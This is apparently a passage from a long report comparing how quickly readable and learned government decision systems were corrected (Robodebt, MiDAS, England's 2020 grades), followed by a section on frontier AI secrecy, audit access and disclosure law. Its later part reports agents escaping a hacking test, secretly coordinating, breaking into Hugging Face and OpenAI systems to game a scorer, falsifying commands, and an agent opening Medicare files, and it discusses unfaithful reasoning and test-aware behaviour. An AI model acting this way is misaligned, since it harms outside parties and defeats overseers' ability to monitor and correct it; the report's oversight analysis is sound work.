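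DHS then ran pilots, in which only about 40% of people made contact. In Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the royal commission interprets this to mean that 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably wrong. DHS still launched the online system fully in September 2016 and began sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the system.

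The complaints came quickly. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the responsible minister in December 2016 and identified averaging as a cause of the false debts. Newspapers ran many similar stories, including one about a young man's suicide. The royal commission found that the minister, Alan Tudge, knew by January 2017 that DHS was sending inaccurate debt notices. AAP's *Ministers taken to task for unlawful robodebt scheme* reports that the commission also found he made some improvements but wasn't open to changing the basic method.

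The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had a good chance to end the scheme that year. DSS sent him a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who thought DHS could rely on averages "as a last resort" but cited no law or court ruling. DSS gave him the 2014 advice only when he pressed for it. DSS officials then told him, falsely, that DHS had since changed the scheme to meet the lawyers' concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled him.

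The Ombudsman independently examined the scheme's business rules and reported in April 2017 that they accurately reflected the law. DSS's lawyers had already questioned the calculation he approved. Ministers later cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled against the government on Robodebt five times and testified that he later lost his post (The New Daily, 2024). He also told the royal commission that DHS usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake (The New Daily, 2023), but it never appealed any of the rulings that a robodebt was unlawful. The tribunal didn't publish its lower-level decisions, so an appeal would have made the reasoning public. DHS followed the tribunal's orders for each person who won but kept averaging everyone else's income. *Official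 never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the official in charge of DHS's internal reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 ruling.

In 2018 another tribunal decision and an article by Carney prompted DSS to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. That August the firm advised in a draft that the law didn't permit averaging. DSS didn't have the draft finalised or act on it.

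Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. Government lawyers told DHS in March that it had no legal basis for the debt in the first case. DHS recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging, but it also sought an opinion from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. He replied in September that averaged pay couldn't establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer base debts on averaging alone. It settled the second case by accepting a court declaration to much the same effect.

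| Who had identified the fault | When | Time until averaging stopped |
|---|---|---|
| DSS's own lawyers | November 2014 | 5 years |
| Welfare charities | December 2016 | 2 years 11 months |
| Tribunal members | From 2017 | 2 to 3 years |
| Clayton Utz, in a draft | August 2018 | 15 months |
| The Solicitor-General | September 2019 | About 2 months |

The lawyers in 2014 had understood the division as well as the Solicitor-General later did. But by the time he gave his advice, a court was about to rule, and officials could hardly ignore what he said.

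Officials had a favourable opinion from 2017 and the Ombudsman's report, so one could argue that nobody had really shown the scheme to be unlawful before 2019. That may excuse people who had seen only those two documents.

Christian Porter, minister for social services from September 2015 to December 2017, said he acted in good faith on the advice he was given. But AAP also reports that the royal commission found the scheme would probably have ended if he had promptly asked for legal advice in early 2017.

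### Repayment and accountability

In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose part of a class action by people with averaged debts. The government then agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. It settled the class action that November, on the day the trial was due to start, for $112 million in compensation. After the royal commission exposed what officials knew, lawyers sought more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million, subject to court approval.

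Holding individuals to account took longer still. In July 2023 the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which decided in June 2024 not to investigate them. Its inspector received more than 1,200 complaints about the decision. Sorensen reports in *Mistake or misconduct?* that the inspector concluded the head of the commission had engaged in misconduct by staying involved despite a close association with one of the six.

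A deputy took over and published her findings on 11 March 2026. She found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the scheme's development as minister and later became prime minister. She didn't refer anyone for prosecution, partly because key admissions made to her investigation couldn't be used in a criminal court. Felicity de Somerville, who had $11,500 taken from her bank account without warning in 2017, called the outcome "grossly disappointing", as Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026) reports.

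Only one of the 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) calls for agencies to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. Several others deal with what went wrong after people had understood the fault. For example, the Commission recommended that agencies attach legal advice to cabinet proposals, help the Ombudsman with investigations, and finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important rulings.

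### Did it help that the fault was simple?

There is a good case that the method's readability sped up its correction. Carney said he was alarmed when he read the budget papers, before DHS had sent any letters. The charities named the cause within three months of the full launch, and journalists could explain it to readers who had never claimed a benefit. Lawyers could show without an expert witness that a yearly total doesn't reveal what someone earned in March. The Solicitor-General could reject the whole method at once, whereas a more obscure fault might have left DHS arguing over each debt.

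The method's simplicity also made redress easier. Once the government had accepted that averaging did not prove a debt, it could refund every debt that relied on averaging without first working out what each person had really earned.

But a clear fault also lets an agency see which cases it will lose. DHS could cancel one person's debt before a judge ruled on the method, and keep collecting from people who hadn't sued. Readability gave critics a strong argument quite early, but officials were able to ignore it for almost three years. Robodebt is therefore strong evidence against the idea that agencies promptly stop what critics have shown to be wrong, but it isn't evidence that readability was useless.

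### The same scheme with a learned model

DHS could instead have fitted a model to its past manual reviews, used it to predict how much each person owed, and demanded that amount from anyone who didn't reply. The man who worked from July to December might then have received a bill for $2,900 that nobody could explain.

He could still have used his payslips to show that his own debt was false. The charities would have had more trouble explaining why so many other debts were false, and DHS could have dismissed those debts as isolated mistakes. To prove that they weren't isolated, the Ombudsman would have had to recheck a random sample of cases. The model might also have been more accurate than dividing by 26, in which case fewer people would have complained.

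The legal objection would have been at least as strong, though. The law required DHS to use a person's actual income in each fortnight, and a prediction based on other people's files is no better evidence of that than a yearly average. A lawyer could have made this point without seeing the model's weights. Officials who were willing to mislead the Ombudsman about a simple averaging calculation could also have misled him about a model.

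The scheme would probably have lasted somewhat longer if it had used a learned model. The charities identified averaging as the fault three months after the full launch, and the scheme ran for another 35 months. If finding the fault in a learned model had taken a year and nothing else had changed, the scheme would have run for 47 months instead of 38, or about a quarter longer. This estimate is rough, because lawyers might have needed longer to prepare a case, or ministers might have given up sooner on a model that their own staff couldn't explain.

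Better evidence could come from an agency that replaced a written rule with a learned model but kept the same appeals process. Researchers could also run an experiment in which tribunal members review false debts. Half would see the averaging rule and half would see only a model's prediction, and the researchers would count how many cases each group needed to review before concluding that the fault was general. The experiment would measure how much readability speeds up understanding and proof, but not how long a minister would take to act on the result.

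## Were readable rule systems corrected faster than learned ones?

Robodebt kept averaging people's income for 35 months after welfare charities pointed out the fault, although anyone could check the arithmetic. One case can't show whether a learned model would have gone uncorrected for longer. That would require comparing how long it took to correct many systems, some with rules written by people and others with rules fitted to data by software. No published study seems to do this, but two come close.

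Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, used expert suggestions, news reports and official documents to find 61 government decision systems that officials had paused or cancelled in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. About half had already been in use. Officials' doubts about whether the system worked played a part in 31 cases, criticism or protest by civil society in 26, critical journalism in 24 and legal action in 19. The researchers didn't compare systems by how readable they were or measure the time from complaint to cancellation, although their 12 detailed case studies give start and end years for nearly every system.

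Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, built timelines for 40 algorithms that critics wanted abolished, including private products such as chatbots. The owners had abandoned 24 of them, some within days and some after years. The researchers identified seven factors that affected the outcome and its speed, such as whether the public knew about the algorithm, whether outsiders could test it, and how much else depended on it. Readability isn't one of the seven. The cases include both hand-written rules and learned models, but the researchers don't list the type among the details they recorded about each case. They have put the cases online, so someone else could classify them.

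### Starting and stopping the clock

A rough comparison is possible with well-documented government cases. The clock starts when someone outside the agency first makes a documented complaint, which can be a letter, a lawsuit or a press report. It then records three dates separately:

- when the agency or its government first accepts in public that decisions were wrong
- when the faulty decisions end
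- when the agency starts repaying people, or restoring what they lost, as a group

The time to correction runs until the agency stops using the method for good, so partial fixes and temporary suspensions don't end it. For agencies that never announced an end, the end date is the date of the court ruling that found the system unlawful or unreliable.

Timing a correction from the first documented complaint can understate the delay, because people may lose money long before anyone records their objections. Launch dates can overstate it, since a system can work properly for years before a fault appears.

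### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency put the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) into service in October 2013. *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS handled suspected fraud. The software compared the benefits people had claimed with the wages their employers had reported for each quarter. If an employer didn't say in which weeks a person had earned the money, the software spread it evenly over all 13 weeks, much as Robodebt later spread yearly pay over fortnights. Anyone who appeared to have drawn wages and benefits at the same time got a questionnaire.

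The questionnaire asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. The software then applied "logic trees", which are chains of if-then rules. These rules classed someone who ticked "I needed the money" as having committed fraud, even if they had also denied giving false information on purpose. They did the same for anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Many people never saw the questions. The system checked claims going back six years and sent questionnaires to online accounts that former claimants had little reason to open. The emails telling them to log in didn't mention fraud.

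Suppose a woman earns $3,900 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and correctly claims $300 a week in benefits for the other seven. Her employer reports only the total. The software spreads it evenly over all 13 weeks, so it treats her as having earned $300 a week even after she lost her job. It sends her a questionnaire that she doesn't see, and ten days later it finds her guilty of fraud. If the agency treats all her benefits as overpaid, it demands the $2,100 back, plus a penalty of four times that amount and interest of 1% a month. She owes $10,500 before interest, and the state can take it from her tax refund and her wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who later sued, received a demand for $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

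None of these rules was hard to understand. One of the agency's contractors had recommended automation partly because staff were reluctant to find people guilty of fraud, which they considered too harsh.

In April 2015 a group of claimants sued state officials, and four months later, in August, the agency turned off automatic fraud decisions. It's unclear how much the lawsuit had to do with this. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, an appeal ruling in a later case, mentions only problems with some features. State auditors had also criticised the agency in July for how it dealt with undeliverable mail. In November the US Department of Labor reported that Michigan had broken federal law, for instance by deciding that people had lied without staff assessing their intent.

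The agency then began to recheck its findings, and by December 2016 it had overturned 93% of the 22,427 cases it had reviewed, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system had flagged 53,633 cases and that Congressman Sander Levin called for a review of the rest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that it was also checking cases in which staff had taken part. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for people who hadn't appealed.

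| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. This is the error rate for findings of fraud, not the share of people who owed nothing. The agency said that most had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The distinction mattered because the penalty for fraud could be four times the overpayment. In other cases, people hadn't earned the wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits.

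The 44% is also very high for decisions that a person had looked at. Staff could use the same logic trees as the software, so their involvement often added little. It is unclear how many decisions the computer made alone. The agency's press release gives a figure of 64% of the reviewed cases, but the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan cites an agency estimate of 14.8% for the same period. The lower figure may leave out cases where an employee only recorded that no reply had arrived.

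Refunds began in late 2016 and came to more than $20.8 million. Compensation took much longer. Grant Bauserman sued for damages in September 2015, and two others joined him a month later, according to the docket filed with the Michigan Supreme Court (2021). The case depended partly on whether people could claim money from the state for violations of its constitution. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they usually could, according to ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*. The state announced a $20 million settlement three months later, which received final approval on 29 January 2024, according to Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

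More than 3,000 people share that money, according to *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*, by their lawyers at Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers. One of the lawyers told Bridge Michigan that all of these people would get back more than they had lost. But Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that, by the agency's own account, the system's errors led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people. The settlement covers only those who had to pay without a chance to defend themselves.

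MiDAS and Robodebt are worth comparing because both spread income over weeks in which people hadn't earned it. Officials in Michigan stopped four months after the first documented complaint, while officials in Australia took 35 months. The rule was equally easy to read in both places, so something else must explain most of the gap. The four-month figure understates Michigan's delay, since the earliest documented complaint is a lawsuit and people had probably complained to the agency before that. Michigan's automatic decisions lasted 22 months from launch.

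### England's exam grades

In 2020 England cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and the education secretary told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to arrange calculated grades instead. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mostly from its results in earlier years, and assigned them in rank order. If a school was allotted two A grades in chemistry, the pupil ranked third got a B even if her teacher had predicted an A. In very small classes the teachers' predictions counted for more.

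The public had very little time to read this formula, though people often describe it as published. Ofqual (2020) told the chair of Parliament's education committee on 6 August that it had explained the principles and some details. It wouldn't publish the complete method until results day, because pupils might work out their grades early or wrongly believe that they had.

There were warnings before then. A research group suggested in a report of 15 June that about 37% of grades for 16-year-olds might fall, according to a comment in a list published by HEPI, a higher-education think tank. On 7 August the Guardian reported that nearly 40% of teachers' A-level grades would be lowered. When 18-year-olds received their A-level results on 13 August, the figure was about 39%, according to Research Professional News' *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*. The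 education secretary promised that pupils could appeal using their mock exam results, but Ofqual withdrew its guidance on these appeals soon after publishing it.

On 17 August the government backed down. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised and said that every pupil would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. The admission, the correction of the faulty decisions and most of the redress all came on that day, four days after the results and nine weeks after the June warning.

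Readability may have helped a little, because critics could explain why a strong pupil at a school with poor past results had lost out. But the most damaging fact was the 39%, which was a count of results, and a newspaper had nearly the right figure before Ofqual published its method. Several other things probably mattered more:

- Everybody got their results on the same morning, whereas Robodebt's letters went out over several years.
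- Schools knew which grades they had submitted, so pupils had something to compare the result with. Tammy Dobbs had no such figure for her care hours in Arkansas.
- The teachers' grades were ready to use. When Arkansas had to stop using its formula, hundreds of applications piled up.
- Universities were filling places for the autumn, so a correction in the following year would have come too late.
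- Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had already switched to teachers' grades, as Lough (2020), in *U-turn will mean A-level and GCSE teacher grades stand*, reported.

Money may also have played a part. Accepting the teachers' grades cost the government little directly, while ending Robodebt meant giving up debts it had expected to collect. The number of people affected can't fully explain the difference, because Robodebt also affected hundreds of thousands of people.

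The reversal also didn't depend on persuading Ofqual that its method was bad. In September, Ofqual told a House of Commons committee that the method had made grades fairer, though it acknowledged that people hadn't found the result fair enough.

### The dates side by side

The bracketed numbers in the table are months since the first documented complaint. A dagger marks a readable formula that statisticians fitted at least partly to data. Rotterdam, the Dutch childcare-benefit model and Sweden's model each lack a firm date for either the first complaint or the end. The table includes Pittsburgh's crime predictions and Oregon's child-welfare screening tool because Johnson and colleagues date the start and end of each dispute.

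| System | First complaint | Admission | End of faulty decisions | Group redress begins | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-based** | | | | | |
| Arkansas home care † | May 2016 | Oct 2016 (5) | About Jan 2019 (32) | None recorded | Court docket; Johnson and colleagues |
| Idaho care budgets † | Jan 2012 | By Mar 2016 (50) | Mar 2016 (50) | Unclear | ACLU of Idaho; federal court |
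| MiDAS | Apr 2015 | Dec 2016 (20) | Aug 2015 (4) | Dec 2016 (20) | US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan; FOX 17 |
| Robodebt | Dec 2016 | Nov 2019 (35) | Nov 2019 (35) | May 2020 (41) | Royal commission; government announcements |
| Horizon | By 2010 | Unclear | Dec 2019 (at least 108) | Unclear | High Court |
| BOSCO | 2018 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Civio |
| **Learned** | | | | | |
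| French family benefits † | 2022 | None recorded | Still running (at least 46) | None recorded | La Quadrature du Net; Caf |
| Pittsburgh policing | Oct 2018 | None recorded | By June 2020 (20) | None recorded | Johnson and colleagues |
| Oregon child welfare | Spring 2022 | None recorded | Two weeks later (0.5) | None recorded | Johnson and colleagues |
| Rotterdam | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | |
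| Dutch childcare benefit | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | |
| Sweden | 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Svenska Dagbladet |

Some of these entries are debatable. A judge's order stopped Arkansas's formula for only a few months in 2018, so the time to correction is measured until the formula was replaced, which Johnson and colleagues date to about three years after it was introduced. They also count a 2023 settlement as compensation for the formula, but it went to people who had lost care under the replacement.

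The new French model of January 2026 serves the same purpose as the old one, so it counts here as a partial fix. Michigan turned off automatic fraud decisions but kept the rest of MiDAS, and did not choose a contractor to replace the system until November 2022, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023).

The median time to the end of faulty decisions is 35 months for the five rule-based systems with dates and 20 months for the three learned ones. If readability sped up correction, one would expect the reverse, but the medians change a lot when a single choice changes.

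| What changes | Rule-based median, months | Learned median, months |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35 | 20 |
| Idaho counts as learned | 33.5 | 33 to 35 |
| England's exam grades join the rule-based group | 33.5 | 20 |
| The clock starts at launch | 38 | 48 |

Idaho could reasonably go in either group, because its formula was both fitted to data and readable. Moving it to the other group eliminates the difference between them. Measuring from launch reverses which group was corrected faster, but that result is just as fragile, because it depends on counting from Robodebt's full launch in September 2016. Counting from the 2015 pilots instead would roughly eliminate the difference again.

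The three learned systems without usable dates matter even more. The median time for learned systems would be under a year if all three agencies had stopped using their systems within a year of the first complaint, but close to four years if all three had taken at least four.

The other end points are even less informative, because none of the learned systems with usable dates has a recorded admission or group redress for comparison. For the four rule-based systems with a dated admission, the median time to admission is 27.5 months, or 20 if Idaho is reclassified. The median time to redress for rule-based systems is 41 months, counting Arkansas as unresolved, or 105 if redress in Michigan means the court settlement instead of the first refunds.

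### Why the comparison may mislead

The cases are all failures that became public. Redden and colleagues chose cases that were easy to find in the public domain, and Johnson and colleagues needed enough published material to build a timeline. Neither study includes wrong rules that a caseworker noticed and a programmer fixed within a week, which are the corrections that readability should help most.

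Suppose there are 100 faults in written rules and 100 in learned models. Staff catch and fix 90 of the faults in the rules within a week, but only 50 of those in the models. Each remaining fault becomes a scandal that lasts three years. Someone who studied only the scandals would find a median of three years for both kinds of system and conclude that readability made no difference. Agencies' records of software faults would be much better evidence, because they include faults that were fixed before they became scandals. A researcher could use them to compare the time from report to repair in each kind of system.

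The learned systems also do different work, mostly choosing whom to check or where to send police, while the rule-based ones mainly set payments and debts. People notice when they lose care hours or get a bill, but a family visited by an inspector may never learn that a score prompted the visit. Johnson and colleagues found that campaigns took longer when the people affected didn't know about the algorithm. Measuring from the first complaint leaves out this delay. France's agency began scoring households in 2010, about 12 years before the campaigners' objections that count as its first complaint.

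Many learned systems are also fairly new, and the two that ended quickly were pilots. An agency can drop a pilot without immediately needing another way to pay benefits. Older predictive systems have had very different lifespans. Redden and colleagues give 2015 to 2017 for a child-welfare tool in Illinois, 2016 to 2020 for one that police in Durham, England, used to assess suspects, and 2009 to 2020 for the PredPol crime predictions in Los Angeles. Even basic dates can be uncertain, since Johnson and colleagues start PredPol's history in the city with a 2011 contract.

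Lawsuits also confound the comparison. All six rule-based cases in the table went to court, whereas Pittsburgh and Oregon dropped their tools without a ruling. Johnson and colleagues found that endings forced by courts or government enforcement took much longer than others, often several years. Whether people sue may have little to do with the code. Someone whose care budget has fallen by $20,000 has an obvious claim to bring, while someone who lives on a heavily patrolled street usually doesn't. Campaigners may also go to court mainly when an agency has already refused to listen.

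Politics clearly affected the fast cases. In June 2020, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, Pittsburgh announced that its pilot had ended. Oregon acted two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about tools of this kind, and Oregon senator Ron Wyden had asked the department about racial bias. Neither decision required anyone to read a model. Elections, budgets and a minister's personal stake in a scheme could matter just as much, and a dozen cases are far too few to separate these influences from the effect of readability.

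At most, the cases show that a readable system can stay in use for years after people have identified its fault. Robodebt and the Idaho and Arkansas systems all did, and more readable rules would not have removed the main obstacles to correcting any of them. Correction times for rule-based systems ranged from 4 months to at least 108, a spread much wider than the gap between the two medians.

The cases barely test technical inscrutability, so they don't show that readability is useless or that agencies correct learned models faster. France's model is readable, and Pittsburgh and Oregon gave up their tools without anyone having to establish how readable the tools were. Rotterdam's 500-tree model would be a better test, but its dates are too incomplete to include in the medians.

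## Company secrecy and unreadable models in frontier AI

Rotterdam's welfare model was secret until the city handed it over, and even then it was hard to read. Frontier AI has both problems on a much larger scale. The term refers to the most capable current general-purpose models, mostly large language models from a few companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. These companies also run their models as agents that work through long tasks on a computer and choose their own steps, often with nobody watching.

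### What companies withhold and what they don't know

Some of what overseers can't see is information that companies have but often keep to themselves:

- the data a model learned from, and how much computing power the training took
- which unreleased models the company's own staff use, and for what
- the results of safety tests, and the methods behind them
- logs of incidents, including what an agent did and when the company found out

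Other things are unknown even to the developer:

- what most of the calculations inside the model represent
- whether the reasoning a model writes down reflects the process that produced its answer

Most frontier models write working notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Companies search these notes, usually with another model's help, for signs that an agent is cheating. The notes are mostly in ordinary English, but they are an output of the network and may not show how it reached its result. The network could do part of the work without writing it down, or write down a reason that had little to do with the result. A caseworker's note in a benefits file can be incomplete or misleading in the same way.

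A regulator can order a company to hand over an incident log, but nobody at the company could comply with an order to explain exactly what a model was computing when it broke into someone's server.

### What each level of access lets an examiner find out

Audit access ranges from typing questions into a public chatbot to working inside the company.

| What the examiner gets | What this can establish | What stays out of reach |
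|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | How it responds to the inputs they try | What it would do without the product's safeguards |
| Queries without safeguards, plus the raw reasoning | What the model is able to do, and some signs of cheating | Whether it behaves differently when it suspects a test |
| The weights | What happens when someone retrains the model or alters its internal calculations | What the company's own copies have done |
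| Training records and logs | When a behaviour began, and what happened in an incident | Whether the logs are complete |
| Staff and internal messages | What the company knew, and which records exist | Anything that nobody in the company understands |

The order is rough, since a company can share logs without sharing weights. An examiner who can only send queries is in a position similar to Civio's with Spain's BOSCO program, except that most of what a chatbot does can't be checked against a published regulation.

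Until recently, outside testers could usually do little more than query a model. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, online access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its raw reasoning and a version without the usual guardrails. METR (2026) said that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

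Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model shortly before release misses a lot. By then the company's staff may have used the model for months, and a badly behaved one could already have done damage. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't test by querying the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo tests models for deception and wants embedded evaluation work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the worst incident of 2026 did come from agents in an internal test, mostly running on an unreleased model.

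### How much companies publish

The best measure of public disclosure is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities, which scores companies on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average of just under 41 points, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

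The fall from 58 to 41 probably overstates the change. The researchers rewrote the indicators in 2025 and added companies that had never taken part. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, whereas in 2024 every company submitted its own report. Still, some companies did publish less. AI21 Labs, one of the best scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

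Companies are most secretive about their training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They publish many test results, but seldom with enough detail for anyone to repeat the test. No company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

A company could get all 100 points without knowing what its model's calculations represent, because the index only counts what companies publish.

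### What the law makes them disclose

The EU, California and New York now require the largest developers to disclose some of this. In the EU, the AI Act sets the duties, and companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

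| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Commission can enforce the underlying Act from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the public gets | Summaries of safety documents, where needed | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | A safety framework |
| What officials get | The full framework, a report on each model, serious incidents | Serious incidents, and summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Serious incidents |
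| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |

California's definition of an incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts if someone is killed or injured, and a model deceiving its developer counts if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that reads strangers' medical files without physically harming anyone may well not qualify. Companies can also redact trade secrets from what they publish. The state's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports, so officials may know about incidents that the public can't learn about through a records request.

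All these duties cover only what a company already knows. None of the three texts requires a developer to be able to read its model before releasing it.

The European Commission began using its powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had reported the requests by the 26th. One set asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

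dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. If the answers are also insufficient, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

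By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, and it seems to have published no finding or fine since. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. One possible reason is that the agents were running in the companies' own tests, not in a product on sale in Europe. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

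### Two obstacles in the incidents of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had opened files in Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later. OpenAI already had the information the government needed, so no advance in reading neural networks would have shortened this delay. A company may reasonably take a few days to investigate before alarming anyone.

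In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack practice targets in a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then gave access to two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety groups. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on their six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack.

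These records changed the public account. *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* says Platformer had repeated an error in reporting that the agents wanted the answer key. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn about the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had obtained an answer. Discovering this took the transcripts and some time, but no new scientific method. Platformer also notes that OpenAI didn't have to make this much public.

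OpenAI controlled what the visitors could investigate. It first planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts. Redwood Research lists what the agreement left out, including message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. Outsiders still know very little about the break-in to OpenAI's systems, although it may matter more than the attack on Hugging Face.

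The investigators had full access to the transcripts but couldn't read them all, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also couldn't rule out that the model doing the analysis had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained commands that an agent had falsified. These problems resemble those of a very large, old benefits program, and more staff and better-protected logs would help with both.

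The investigators also found passages of reasoning they weren't sure how to interpret. This is closer to technical inscrutability, but it was a minor problem here because most of the notes were plain enough to quote. For example, one agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the other agents.

The written reasoning was among the best evidence the investigators had. OpenAI reports that reasoning is harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September. This is worrying because if hundreds of agents running on such a model broke out of a test, an examiner with every transcript might still not learn what they were trying to do. Removing all of OpenAI's restrictions on outsiders would not solve this problem, although outsiders know about it only because OpenAI disclosed it.

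California sued OpenAI in November, and the lawsuit may bring out more records because a court can order the company to produce documents, as a judge did with Idaho's budget formula. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, an allegation OpenAI can contest.

### Evaluators inside the companies

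In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies have started doing this, but OpenAI's programme is clearly narrower than Altman promised.

Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work and already runs a joint business group with it. These ties weaken Accenture's independence from the start. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give METR employee-like access.

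A separate METR project at Anthropic, which began in August, shows what outsiders can learn with this level of access. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that outsiders also learned of three internal models that had finished training between July and October. METR also read the private version of a company risk report and disagreed with part of it. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already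 crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of it.

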